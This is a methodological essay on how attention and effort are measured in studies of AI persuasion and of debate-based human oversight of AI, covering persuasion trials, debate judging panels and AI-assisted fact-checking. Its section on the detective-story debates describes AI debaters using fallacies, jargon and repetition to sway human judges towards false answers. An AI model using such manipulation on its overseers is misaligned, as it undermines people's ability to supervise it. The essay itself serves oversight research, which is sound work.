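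A statistical test found no significant difference in attrition between the conditions (p = 0.064), but a result so close to the usual 0.05 threshold is weak reassurance that the rates were equal. With 29% of outcomes missing in every condition, replacing them with the lowest and highest possible scores would give bounds on the difference between two conditions that are almost six points apart on the study's 0–10 scale. The study can support its conclusions only if the missing people resembled those who stayed.

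Attrition differed greatly between Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, though both used CloudResearch's Connect and required at least three exchanges with an AI. In the first, on housing policy, about 1% of people left after assignment. In the second, on 15 political topics, 7.9% left the control group, 10.3% left after a general warning and 11.6% left after a warning that also said which side the AI would take. Together, the experiments suggest that warnings cut persuasion by 48%. The figure was 46% when the researchers excluded the more specific warning, but dropout could still have affected that estimate because people also left more often after the general warning than in the control group. The first experiment is better evidence that warnings reduce persuasion, since its warning did so and almost nobody dropped out.

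Talk2AI lost most of its participants because taking part was so demanding. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions, and quality filters then removed 44. One filter excluded anyone who gave the same answer to all 24 personality and attitude questions in a session, which people could easily pass by changing a single answer. The 770 people who remained were willing to argue with a chatbot for four weeks, so changes in their opinions may not be typical of the people who dropped out.

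### Inattention, politeness and effects that last

Participants who think the researchers want them to change their minds may say they have, which psychologists call a demand effect. An ordinary control group doesn't remove this problem, because participants who chat about a non-political topic have no reason to move their ratings in either direction, while those whose partner spends 14 minutes defending a policy can easily guess which answer the researchers want.

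In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered, to look for lasting changes. About 69% of persuadees from the first three experiments (2,782 people) rated their issues again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that inattention or a wish to please them cannot easily explain effects that last for months.

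Careless answers mostly dilute effects, so the point about inattention is right but doesn't need a follow-up to support it. If people were more careless in the follow-up than in the original study, the true effect may have faded less than the measured effect did.

The argument about politeness is only partly convincing. Someone who moved a slider to be agreeable would have little reason to give the same answer ten months later, so the surviving 1.9 points probably reflect real changes of mind. But the other 11 points disappeared, and both politeness and genuine persuasion would fade. All 12.9 points may have been real, in which case 15% of the effect survived, or 5 points may have been politeness, in which case 24% of the remaining 7.9 survived. The follow-up fits both accounts equally well. The same ambiguity applies to the 2025 experiments, in which between 36% and 42% of the effect of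 talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

Politeness is less likely to distort the comparison between AI and human persuaders, because the researchers didn't tell persuadees which kind of partner they had. If politeness added the same amount to both effects, it would cancel out when they were compared. But it wouldn't if the AI's longer and more insistent messages made the desired answer more obvious. In the follow-up, AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans.

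Researchers can test for politeness more directly by making it cost participants money. In the fourth experiment, persuadees could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 points more. Giving up money is better evidence than moving a slider, but £1 is not much, and the conversation was obviously meant to produce a donation. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

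A quiz with right and wrong answers provides a stronger test. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer to be polite would therefore have cost them money. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, but accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for wrong answers.

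Laziness could have the same result if some quiz takers accepted every suggestion without thinking, but it can't fully explain the scores. If 22% of people always did what Claude said and everyone else answered as if alone, accuracy would be about 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers, which matches the actual result, and 77% when Claude argued for right answers. The actual figure for right answers was 82.4%, so at least some people must have been more willing to accept good advice than bad.

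Claude's influence also faded over the ten questions, in a pattern that suggests quiz takers were paying attention. Compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when Claude argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers were less likely to follow its later suggestions. Fatigue would not explain why quiz takers became more resistant only when Claude argued for wrong answers.

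Another approach is to tell participants what the AI is trying to do. If they want to please the researchers, this should make them report a larger change. Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against a large demand effect, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the original effect.

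*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a more detailed disclosure. The researchers had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, the chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points. When participants first read the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift was 6.3 points. Orchinik and Rand's warnings had a similar effect.

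These results suggest that people don't automatically go along with a persuader once they know its aim. The results don't rule out demand effects, though, because participants who have just read that an AI may manipulate them could conclude that the researchers hope to see resistance. If so, the warnings look more protective than they are. Costello and colleagues' simple announcement gave less of a hint about what the researchers wanted, which may be one reason it made little difference.

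### How hard human persuaders try

Studies that compare AI with human persuaders also depend on how hard the human persuaders try. If they type only a few words, AI will appear to have a larger advantage than it would over people who made an effort. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but results varied widely with study design. Factors such as the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message explained about 82% of the variation between studies. Differences in the human persuaders' effort are another plausible reason the studies disagree.

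Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human persuaders every chance against the AI. They recruited ordinary Prolific users, the winners of a persuasion tournament, fundraisers from a British firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Many of the debaters later returned for coaching based on conversations with the AI that had beaten them. The table shows effects in points on the attitude scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

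| Persuaders | Effect | Hourly pay | Average bonus per conversation | Paid research | Practice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | £12 | None | None | None |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | £24 | About £8 | None | 13 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | £140 | None | None | None |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | £30 | About £8.50 | About 8 hours | About 5 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | £30 | About £10 | About 16 hours | About 25 |

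In every group except the random laypeople, the four best performers could also win prizes of £250 to £1,000. The top tenth of the random laypeople received £10 each. AI still did better than all five groups, by 4.1 to 8.2 points.

The groups in the table differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effects of money and skill. The tournament began with 1,154 people, and the researchers invited roughly the top 10% to the main study. These people had shown some talent, had practised in 13 conversations, received twice the hourly pay of random laypeople and earned a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were. Any of these differences could have produced their 2.5-point advantage over random laypeople. The debaters had years of training, but they also had 21 days' notice, paid research time and a say in which issues the study would use.

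Pay alone doesn't determine the ranking, since the fundraisers earned £140 an hour and were slightly less persuasive than tournament winners who earned £24. This doesn't show that pay has no effect, because the fundraisers also had no practice conversations or per-conversation bonus and took part in a different experiment. To isolate the effect of pay, the researchers would have to randomly offer different amounts to people from the same group.

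The comparison of debaters before and after coaching comes closest to isolating one influence, because it involves the same people. The 43 who returned wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. They had also gained experience and done more research, so coaching alone may not explain these changes.

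Other evidence suggests that the debaters were already working hard. They wrote an average of 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. At that speed, a debater would need more than eight minutes to write one of the AI's 294-word replies. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage over the experts therefore seems to come from how much it can write rather than from a lack of human effort.

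There is also little sign that a few lazy persuaders pulled down a group's average. If a fifth of random laypeople had made no effort and persuaded nobody, the others would have needed an average effect of 5.9 points to produce the overall 4.7. Individual effects would then have had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, but the researchers estimated a typical standard deviation of 0.7 points within their groups. However, random laypeople held only about eight conversations each, too few to measure anyone's ability precisely. Persuaders also didn't become less effective as they held more conversations.

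Liu and colleagues' human persuaders are harder to judge. They earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting, and Liu and colleagues describe them as highly incentivised. But Hackenburg and colleagues based the pay of their random laypeople, the lowest-paid group in the table, on this study, so the two groups are comparable. Liu and colleagues' human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, over about two messages, while Claude wrote 70.

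Fourteen words may be enough to tell someone the answer to a trivia question. The humans did raise accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when arguing for right answers, and they lowered it by the same amount when arguing for wrong ones. Their influence stayed steady over the ten questions, so either they never tired or they made the same modest effort throughout. Because everyone had the same incentives, we can't tell from the study how much harder people would have tried for more money.

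Human performance varied much more in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). 124 Prolific users tried to persuade a simple computer program to choose one of three proposals by telling it some facts and withholding others. They earned $15 an hour, plus $1 for each success. Some never succeeded, while others succeeded nearly every time.

One version of the game showed the program's knowledge and preferences on screen, while another required players to ask for this information. Humans succeeded in 22% of games with the information on screen and 29% without it. In both versions, they asked for all of it about 40% of the time. Asking for information already on the screen suggests that some players hadn't read it or hadn't understood how to use it. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games when it had the information, but comparing it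 with people who may have missed that information gives little evidence of what careful humans could do.

### Keeping persuaders from using AI

To keep human persuaders from using chatbots, Liu and colleagues relied on warning participants that web searches and AI tools were strictly forbidden and that anyone who used them would be excluded. Participants had a financial reason to break this rule, since a chatbot could have supplied both the answer to a trivia question and an argument for it. Their very short messages suggest that few of them pasted in AI-written arguments, but some could have looked up a fact and stated it briefly in their own words.

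Hackenburg and colleagues instead built restrictions into the software. They disabled copy and paste. They also prevented human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply, so that everyone composed their messages during the conversation. The pace of the conversation would have made it difficult to retype a chatbot's answer from another device.

The content of the messages also suggests that the coached debaters did not often retype AI-written messages. They made roughly 4.6 factual claims per conversation, or about 1.7 per 100 words, while the AI that had to write at human length and speed made about 12, or roughly 3.4 per 100 words. If the debaters had often retyped AI-written messages, their density of claims should have been closer to the AI's.

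The researchers acknowledge that their software's restrictions may have slowed the human persuaders. Fundraisers and campaigners who work by text can normally paste in prepared answers, but the experiment measures how persuasive people are when they have to type everything themselves. That is the right comparison for studying human ability, but it may underestimate how persuasive a professional with a library of prepared arguments would be.

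### What turns, words and minutes measure

Researchers often treat long conversations as a sign that persuadees were engaged, but the number of turns, words and minutes also depends on the persuader and the software. In Talk2AI, for example, every session had exactly ten turns. The first message had to be at least 50 words long, and the screen suggested ways to challenge the AI, such as asking for details or questioning its certainty. These rules made it harder to finish the session with little effort, but researchers couldn't use the number of turns to tell who wanted to continue. A participant who argued back may have been following the suggestions on the screen.

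Time is a particularly misleading measure of attention in comparisons between humans and AI. Persuadees talking to a coached debater completed 4.7 turns on average and waited 110 seconds for each reply, so a typical one spent more than eight minutes waiting. Persuadees talking to the AI waited only a few seconds in total and could spend the rest of the time reading and typing. Two 14-minute conversations may therefore involve very different amounts of attention.

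Longer conversations aren't necessarily more persuasive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent more time in the conversation. Yet the chatbot moved their attitudes only half as far, and they reported arguing against it more. If the researchers had measured engagement by message count, they would have concluded that the more engaged group was harder to persuade, when reading the instructions had probably caused both differences.

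The amount of text is equally hard to interpret. Costello and colleagues told the AI to be brief in one condition, which cut its average output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, with no detectable loss of persuasion. A single message retained an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, even though it gave participants no turns. In the 2025 political experiments, by contrast, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from attention, because a person can skim a message but has to reply at least twice in a conversation.

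Dropping people who wrote too little or finished too fast is a post-treatment exclusion, which can bias the results because the treatment may have affected how much they wrote or how fast they finished. If Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had removed everyone who stopped after the required two messages, they would probably have removed more people from the control group than from the group that saw the instructions. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which players wrote fewer than ten characters per message or spent under five seconds per turn. This removes obvious carelessness, but players who could see the program's preferences could win with a single message, so the rule might also have excluded some efficient players who typed very little for the rest of the game.

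Questions about what people remember aren't a reliable substitute. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 97.8% of participants who saw a label saying that the chatbot was AI correctly remembered it. But 29.5% of the control group, who saw no label, also remembered one. They had worked out that they were talking to an AI and probably assumed that a label had said so. A question about the label would therefore count some people as attentive even if they hadn't read it.

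Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring effort before assignment. In the 2025 experiments, every participant explained their first rating in a text box before the software assigned them to a condition. The AI's arguments can't have affected that explanation, so researchers could compare the AI's effect on people who wrote a thoughtful answer with its effect on people who wrote a few words. If the AI shifted both groups' ratings by similar amounts, low effort at the start would be unlikely to have diluted the overall result by much.

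## Keeping human judges attentive in debate experiments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so training AI systems to win debates should make them more truthful, provided that judges read the refutations.

When debate fails to improve accuracy, either the arguments didn't help or the judges didn't follow them, and the accuracy figure alone can't show which. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In later experiments, researchers put much more work into their judges.

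### Leaderboards and a penalty for length

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six belonged to the research team. The questions were about science-fiction stories. Debaters could read the whole story, while judges saw only the arguments and the short passages debaters quoted. After each round, the judge could ask questions and decide whether to continue the debate.

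Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their verdict, so they gained nothing by rushing. They also competed on a leaderboard that ranked them by their average score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t.

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who answers 50–50 without requesting any scores −1. Without the penalty for extra rounds, judges could keep asking for quotations until they had read much of the story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate helps people who know less than the debaters.

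A penalty for length could also make judges stop too soon, though this one was small. For a judge who is 80% sure, another round is worth the penalty if it is likely to raise their accuracy to about 83%. In debates between humans, better information raised judges' scores by an average of 0.09 points per round, nearly twice the penalty. Even so, a quarter of the wrong verdicts in these debates came after a single round, before either debater had replied to the other. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round, or rewarding correct verdicts more.

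When humans argued the cases, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no detectable advantage. Lazy judges are an unlikely explanation for this null result, because judges from the same small group, under the same scoring rule, had done better with human debates. The debaters differed more than the judges did, with GPT-4 quoting only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters. In debates, 35% of what GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations. A second condition in which the same judges succeed can greatly help researchers interpret a null result.

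Michael and colleagues also read through the wrong verdicts to identify their causes. The judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of wrong verdicts from human debates, compared with 20% of those from consultancies. But debate led to fewer wrong verdicts, so these lapses made up a similar share of all verdicts, about 6% for debate and 5% for consultancy.

### A trained and filtered panel

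In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions, but AI systems did all the arguing. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral. After a training phase, they kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed most with other judges' and who gave the best explanations. They deliberately didn't select judges for correct answers, because someone supervising a more capable AI would have no answer key.

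This selection took place before the main test, so it avoids the bias of post-treatment exclusion. But judges can agree because they have all made the same mistake. If most of the group believes a misleading argument, filtering by agreement removes the few who saw through it. Requiring good explanations helps only if the person grading them can recognise a good reason for an unpopular answer.

The panel then practised for five weeks on seven batches of questions while the researchers adjusted the prompts, the length of the arguments and the AI models. In the main test, judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on a larger set of questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all of these readers had answered correctly, so people with the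 stories would probably score higher than 89% on this test.

The judges seem to have taken their time. They spent more than a thousand hours on at most 6,476 verdicts, an average of at least nine minutes each. A transcript had no more than 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

Khan and colleagues examined the 161 wrong verdicts and found that the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the debate errors and 11% of the consultancy errors. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, so these lapses contributed to wrong verdicts in about 3% of debates and 2.4% of consultancies. Perfect attention could have raised debate accuracy by about three points, but it would hardly have changed debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy, since lapses contributed to errors about equally often in both. Some inattentive judges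 would also have been right by luck. If half of them were, about 6% of debate verdicts involved a lapse.

### Why honest confidence earns the highest score

Both teams asked judges how confident they were, which can help to separate considered verdicts from guesses. This works only if judges report what they really think. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives people their highest expected score when they do. The logarithmic formula on the New York leaderboard is one example. Another is the quadratic rule, closely related to the Brier score that Khan and colleagues used to measure how well confidence matched accuracy:

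score = 1 − (1 − q)²,

where q is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. Suppose a judge has a chance c of being right and reports a confidence of r. The expected score is

c × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − c) × [1 − r²] = 1 − c(1 − c) − (r − c)².

Only the last term depends on what the judge reports, and it is zero only if r equals c. The table gives expected scores for a judge who has an 80% chance of being right.

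| Reported confidence | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 80% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| 95% | 0.82 | −0.92 |
| 99% | 0.80 | −1.34 |

Reporting maximum confidence every time can lower a judge's total score under the quadratic rule, even though the highest score for a single verdict goes to a judge who was certain and right. Suppose a judge gives five verdicts and four are right. Reporting 100% instead of 80% each time adds 0.04 for each right verdict, or 0.16 in total, but loses 0.36 on the wrong one, leaving the judge 0.20 worse off.

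If a study paid $1 multiplied by the quadratic score, a judge who is 80% sure but reports 99% would earn an average of four cents less per debate than by reporting 80%. Judges could overlook such a small loss, so researchers should explain the rule with an example instead of expecting judges to discover it. The logarithmic rule penalizes exaggeration more heavily. Under it, the same judge can expect a worse score for reporting 99% than for reporting 50%.

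A leaderboard can slightly distort judges' answers, because someone who cares only about finishing first may exaggerate. A lucky run of extreme answers can beat a careful judge's average, though averaging over many debates makes such luck less likely.

Judges were overconfident in one study and too cautious in another. When Michael and colleagues' judges were at least 95% confident in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Under the study's scoring rule, that much overconfidence lowers a judge's score by at least 0.05 points, about the same as the penalty for another round. Khan and colleagues let judges report between 5% and 95% confidence, and their judges tended to be too cautious about debates. Their confidence was still informative, since 65% of their verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

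### Timed reading on Prolific

Few organisations could recruit a university debate team to supervise AI. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) instead recruited ordinary Prolific users with a 100% approval rate. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who ran the quiz experiment.) Each participant judged one AI-written debate about a detective story, without seeing the story itself. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

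In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a weakness in human judgement. It kept returning to its opening point, committed logical fallacies, described ordinary facts in legal or forensic jargon, or added an extra supporting reason to lengthen its case. The other side argued plainly. The researchers gave each style to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, so they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

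The researchers took several steps to make participants read the debates. Participants first had to identify the aim of the task, and anyone who failed twice could not continue. They then judged a short practice debate and read feedback on how to compare the two sides. In the main debate, they had to open six speeches in order, and could leave each one only after a countdown ended and they had marked it as read. The study paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers had planned a $1 bonus but halved it to save money. With the smaller bonus, a judge whose extra effort raised their chance of being right by 20 percentage points could expect to earn another $0.10.

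The researchers set the countdowns for a reading speed of 600 words a minute, so a whole debate took at least 61 to 83 seconds. This implies debates of roughly 610 to 830 words, which take about two and a half to three and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed. After collecting 400 submissions, the researchers removed 29 people who had read at 400 words a minute or faster and two who had failed a question about the story, leaving 369.

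Participants who satisfied both rules may still not have read carefully. The speed limit required about two minutes on the longest debate, but a participant could spend that time on another tab. The story question was only about what had happened, with answers such as "A valuable necklace went missing", so someone who read the opening speech and ignored the arguments would pass.

The speed limit was also a post-treatment exclusion that the researchers had not preregistered, but it probably didn't create the main result. The share of judges who sided with the first speaker was 66.9% when that speaker used the manipulative style and 49.7% when the second speaker used it. Liu and colleagues report half of that gap, 8.6 points, as the shift towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They planned for 160 judges in each of these groups, and the exclusions left 148 and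 149. If every missing judge had sided against the manipulative speaker, the shift would still have been about 4.4 points.

The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had first tested the manipulated debates on six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the manipulative side and none away from it. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rhetoric selected for its effect, though a debater trained to win would select its rhetoric in much the same way.

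In debates without manipulation, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulative style. Manipulative rhetoric therefore seems to have helped second speakers but not first speakers. Only 72 people judged the debates without manipulation, so this pattern needs a larger test.

### Could inattention explain the preference for the first speaker?

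Speaking order had a larger effect than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall. Inattention could produce this pattern. Suppose 22% of judges sided with the first speaker and ignored the rest of the debate, while the others were equally accurate in either order. That would produce the observed 22-point gap, and the attentive judges would have been right about 53% of the time.

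This explanation fits the rhetoric result less well. The manipulative styles appeared only in the third to sixth speeches, after both sides had set out the facts, so judges who stopped reading before then could not have responded to them. If 22% of judges stopped that early, the shift among the rest would have been about 11 points, and their inattention would have made the effect of rhetoric look smaller. Skimming is harder to rule out, because a judge who glances at each speech may notice that one side wrote more or used technical words but not check whether those words meant anything.

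The judges' explanations suggest that many had taken in the details. About two-thirds wrote an optional explanation, and of the 242 that the researchers analysed, only 17 gave a hunch or no reason. In the story about the necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. This shows that the judges who relied on physical evidence remembered a specific clue from the debate, but not that looking for such evidence makes people accurate. The main physical clue, marks from high heels in a carpet, pointed to the culprit, so anyone who had chosen the culprit was likely to mention it.

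The preference for the first speaker might also come from the stories. The true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always spoke second in the other two. With only four stories, the two in which the true side spoke second could have been harder, although Liu and colleagues say the design is balanced and avoids confounding.

Other figures in their paper count against that explanation. The stories come from a website where readers vote on who did it. Counting only votes for the culprit or the innocent suspect in the debate, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 58% and 86% in the two where it spoke second. The six AI models, judging the same plain debates as the human participants, gave five correct verdicts out of 12 when the true side spoke first and eight out of 12 when it spoke second. Neither comparison suggests that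 the stories where the true side spoke second were harder, although human judges may have found different things difficult.

Switching the order of the speakers within each story would show whether order matters. Testing whether inattention is the cause would require another change, such as putting a decisive fact in the first speech for some judges and in the last for others. Judges who read everything should use the fact in either position.

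### Debate and consultancy with paid strangers

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judges were also Prolific users. They chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and rated their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate or questioned a single AI consultant, and chose again. Debaters had to keep each turn within 100 words, so a debate was at most about 600 words long.

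Across five experiments, including some in which judges discussed the debate in groups, the researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded people who finished quickly or failed an attention check, which came after the debate or consultancy and asked about something neither side disputed. They also removed some responses at random where too many judges had started with correct beliefs, or too many with incorrect ones. Random removal does no harm, but the other two kinds of exclusion are post-treatment. If about 27% of the people assigned to debate were missing, and debate would not have changed their accuracy, the gain for everyone assigned would be about 12 points instead of the reported 16.

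The reported gain from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below chance. If they had all ignored the debate and guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. With so few judges, 57.6% isn't clearly different from 50%.

The judges' changes of mind are better evidence that they followed the debate. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) abandoned it. Judges who were guessing would have switched at similar rates whichever answer they started with.

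In the consultancy condition, judges did switch answers at similar rates whether they started out right or wrong. Of the 41 who started with the right answer, 18 abandoned it, and 16 of the other 39 adopted it, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This could mean the judges weren't trying, but attentive people could have produced the same result by trusting the consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a bigger increase than among debate judges.

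Effort may also have differed between the conditions. Consultancy judges had to think of questions, yet they earned an average of £11.48 an hour, compared with £16.93 for debate judges. The researchers adjusted pay during the project as they learned how long each task took, so the pay difference wasn't a test of incentives. But if lower pay made consultancy judges less careful, it could explain some of debate's advantage.

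Some judges may have looked up the answers. The researchers told participants not to use search engines or chatbots, but a chatbot could have answered many of the questions, since leading models got about 85% or more right without seeing a debate. However, cheating could explain debate's advantage only if debate judges cheated more, because consultancy judges could have looked up the same facts and their accuracy didn't improve.

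The closest earlier study was Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the earlier study divided judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical beliefs and used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Each judge also saw more than one debate, so habits or fatigue from one could carry over to the next.

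People may care more about a debate on a familiar controversy such as vaccines than one on supersonic aircraft, but they can also answer from memory without reading it. Disengaged judges would usually be right if they held mainstream beliefs and wrong if they were sceptics, so the group's accuracy would depend on how many of each the researchers recruited. Recording each judge's answer before and after the debate helps, because the answers of people who ignore the debate should stay the same.

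### Trained panels and ordinary crowds

| Study | Judges | Measures to ensure effort | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, most with debating experience | Leaderboard, feedback after each debate | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 chosen from 30 trained workers | Training, selection on agreement and explanations | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% without help |
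| Liu and colleagues | 369 Prolific users | Timed reading, practice, bonus, speed limit | About 52% | None without debate |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 92 Prolific users | Attention check, removal of the fastest | 58% | 41% before the debate |

The trained panels were roughly 30 points more accurate than the crowds, but better attention probably explains only part of that. Disengagement alone could lower accuracy from 88% to 58% only if about 79% of judges were guessing, assuming guesses are right half the time. The tasks also differed. In the first two studies, debaters could prove their claims with quotations that software had checked, and 81% of Khan and colleagues' judges who answered a feedback survey said they relied mostly on those quotations. The crowds had no such evidence. Giving the same transcripts to both kinds of judge would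 show how much training and selection contribute, but nobody has done this.

Results from the trained panels are most relevant to an AI developer that can employ a few dozen people, train them for weeks and reserve them for important decisions. They show that human inattention need not be the main obstacle when a debate contains checkable evidence, since the most common problem in the debates that Khan and colleagues reviewed was the honest side's poor use of evidence. The panel results are weaker evidence about oversight that depends on thousands of quick judgements, such as the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. The Prolific studies are closer to that kind of work. Careless judges are part of what those studies should measure, so researchers who remove everyone who skims may overestimate how well the system would work.

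A company that relies on a crowd could try to filter verdicts by confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges who read a debate, alone or before a group discussion, were right 61% of the time, and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. But in the detective study, judges who chose either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. A filter that works for one kind of question may therefore select the most misled judges on another.

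Combining several verdicts has a similar limit. If three judges make independent errors, each is right with probability a, and the majority decides, the group's accuracy is

a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

If three judges make errors independently, taking their majority vote raises accuracy from 88% to 96%, or from 58% to 62%. The trained panel's accuracy rose to between 95% and 98% when Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts weighted by confidence, and majority votes of three Prolific users reached 62.5% in the study of unfamiliar technologies. But when the true side spoke second in the detective debates, judges were right only 41% of the time, so adding more judges would have made the final verdict less accurate, with a majority vote of three expected to be right 37% of the time.

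## Oversight experiments that vary pay, practice and required effort

Accepting an AI's answer without checking it can be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who checks its answers is right 85% of the time, and each correct answer earns $0.50. Checking then earns the judge an extra $0.05 per question on average. If it takes three minutes, it also uses up time worth $0.60 at $12 an hour. Checking is worthwhile only if

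(accuracy with checking − accuracy of the AI) × reward > cost of checking.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cost-benefit account of this kind. It argued that people choose when to engage, whereas some researchers had blamed over-reliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Their over-reliance on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the AI's explanations were, and larger rewards for correct answers reduced it.

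Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's answer with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

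Effort reliably improves accuracy in a maze task because a person who tries hard enough can trace the path. Extra effort may help much less with some of the questions people face when overseeing a capable AI.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effects of pay, practice and different forms of AI help in a realistic oversight task. Prolific participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct verdicts for all 1,918 sentences.

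The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for participants working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of participants was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

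Next, the researchers tested nine forms of AI help on the difficult sentences, each with a separate group averaging about 72 people. The table shows the average accuracy of individual participants in three of the conditions.

| What participants saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
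| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 70% |

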